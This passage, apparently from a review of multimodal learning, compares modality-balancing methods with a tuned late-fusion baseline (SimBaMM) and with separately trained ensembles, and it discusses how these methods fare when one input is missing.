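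The gap depends on the trained model as well as the dataset, so a prediction from one set-up may fail in another. OGM-GE had opposite effects on Kinetics-Sounds for Vo and colleagues and for Xiong and colleagues, which fits the idea that a large gap predicts a gain in accuracy. The AVE result doesn't fit, because OGM-GE slightly lowered accuracy for Xiong and colleagues despite a gap of 39.3 points. The shortfall of the weaker branch should be a better predictor than the gap because it estimates how much that branch could recover, but measuring it requires a unimodal reference.

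### Balancing methods against a tuned baseline

As on CREMA-D, all these gains depend on the strength of the baseline. Rheude and colleagues re-implemented 19 methods and compared them with a tuned version of SimBaMM, their simple late-fusion baseline, on nine datasets. CREMA-D is the only one with just sound and images. The others are medical datasets or combine text, sound and video, and the largest has 488,131 people and 23 modalities.

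They also surveyed the evaluations in the original papers. None had tuned all methods under a common protocol or tested for statistical significance. Cross-validation was used in 11% of the papers, and 21% reported error bars. In their own comparison, they searched for good settings for SimBaMM and used these as the starting point for tuning the other methods.

They then used a Bayesian model of the results to estimate how each method would compare with SimBaMM on a new dataset. Differences of up to one point counted as a tie. The table gives the estimated probability of each outcome, in %, for the version of SimBaMM that represents each modality by one vector:

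| Method | SimBaMM better | Tie | Method better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled Mamba | 3 | 67 | 30 |
| MMPareto | 13 | 67 | 19 |
| ARL | 30 | 47 | 23 |
| OGM-GE | 77 | 16 | 6 |
| AUG | 97 | 1 | 2 |
| DGL | 98 | 0 | 2 |

No method had more than a 30% chance of a meaningful gain over SimBaMM, the tuned baseline. The best, Coupled Mamba, is a fusion design, not a balancing method. Its chance of winning is 64% if differences under half a point count as ties, but 4% if differences under two points do. SimBaMM was not reliably better than the best single-modality model, with a 53% chance of winning and a 41% chance of losing, so it too still had the problem that balancing methods try to solve.

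Some results favour balancing. On CH-SIMS, OGM-GE reached 56.2%, compared with 52.8% for the better version of SimBaMM and 54.6% for text alone. Vo and colleagues also found that OGM-GE helped there. But the standard deviations across folds were 3 to 6 points, so the comparison on this dataset alone proves little.

Developers of balancing methods could object that the comparison is unfair. Rheude and colleagues concede that starting from SimBaMM's settings may have introduced a bias, and that they applied some methods to tasks they weren't designed for. Their wider search of AUG's settings addresses the concern about settings, but only for AUG.

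Results for MMPareto suggest that the concern is still justified for other methods. Xu and colleagues reported 80.0% accuracy for it on CREMA-D, Wei and colleagues 70.2%, Vo and colleagues 65.5% and Rheude and colleagues 44.0%. Speakers shared between the training and test sets may inflate the higher figures, but 44.0% is 17 points below an audio-only model in the same experiment. Separating the speakers is unlikely to explain such a low score, since MMPareto reached 61.2% on new speakers in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*. Rheude and colleagues probably used poor settings for this dataset.

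### Separately trained networks

An even simpler alternative is to avoid joint training altogether. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification* trains each network on one modality with its own loss, then averages the class scores. For one audio network and one visual network, the result is

$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(W_a\varphi_a + b_a\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(W_v\varphi_v + b_v\right)$$

This is a late-fusion classifier with its weights halved, so a jointly trained network of the same size could represent the same function. The two differ only in how they are trained. With separate losses, neither encoder can shrink the error signal that reaches the other.

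The paper compares ensembles with late-fusion networks that have the same encoders, and therefore nearly the same number of parameters. The main tests use an artificial dataset with two modalities, made by pairing different CIFAR-100 pictures of the same class. Giving one modality fewer training pictures makes it weaker. Ensembles of two separately trained networks beat five balancing methods (AUG, InfoReg, MMPareto, OGM-GE and ReconBoost) at every level of imbalance. Plain late fusion did about as well as the balancing methods, and better when the modalities were equally strong.

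Mixing modalities did not always give the best ensemble. When the weaker modality had 5% of the pictures and the stronger one 95%, the best ensemble of two used only networks trained on the stronger modality. In ensembles of four or more, including networks for the weaker modality helped.

The paper's inverse-loss rule for allocating networks predicts this change. If the two modalities' losses are 0.5 and 3, the stronger modality should get 86% of the networks. This rounds to both networks in an ensemble of two, but in an ensemble of eight, the weaker modality gets one. Like ARL and IIBalance, the rule gives the weaker modality a smaller role than the stronger one.

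The artificial dataset suits ensembles because the two pictures in a pair are related only by their class, so a joint model has no interaction to learn. The paper reports the same advantage for ensembles on real datasets, including CREMA-D and Kinetics-400, but limits its main claim to networks trained from random weights. It also finds that ensembles beat the intermediate-fusion designs it tested, which could in principle learn interactions.

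### When one input is missing

Even where balancing does not raise joint accuracy, improving the weaker modality's encoder could help when the stronger input is missing. For example, AUG improved the video branch on new speakers, which could help a system that sometimes receives video without usable sound.

The AVE results of Xiong and colleagues show how much balancing might help when sound is missing. Ordinary joint training and Wu and colleagues' balancing method both had a joint accuracy of 69.7%, but the visual branch was right on 24.6% of clips with joint training and 38.7% with balancing. If one clip in five had no sound and the classifier used its visual branch for those clips, overall accuracy would be about 60.7% with joint training and 63.5% with balancing. If one clip in five had no images instead, joint training would be more accurate, at about 68.5% against 67.9%, because balancing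 weakened the audio branch.

This calculation assumes that the measured branch accuracies would hold for clips that really lack an input. Rheude and colleagues tested missing inputs on a medical dataset with laboratory results, X-rays and heart recordings. SimBaMM, which masks a missing modality, did about as well as three methods designed to handle missing inputs. None of those three methods used balancing, so the test does not show whether balancing would have helped.

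Separately trained networks can also handle missing inputs. If the sound is missing, an ensemble can average the visual networks alone, and their accuracy is not reduced by joint training. To do better in this case, a balancing method would need to produce a more accurate visual branch than a visual-only network of the same size. On Kinetics-Sounds, the IIBalance visual branch was 15 points more accurate than the visual-only model of Xu and colleagues, but a fair comparison would require both models to use the same frames, encoder design and training clips.
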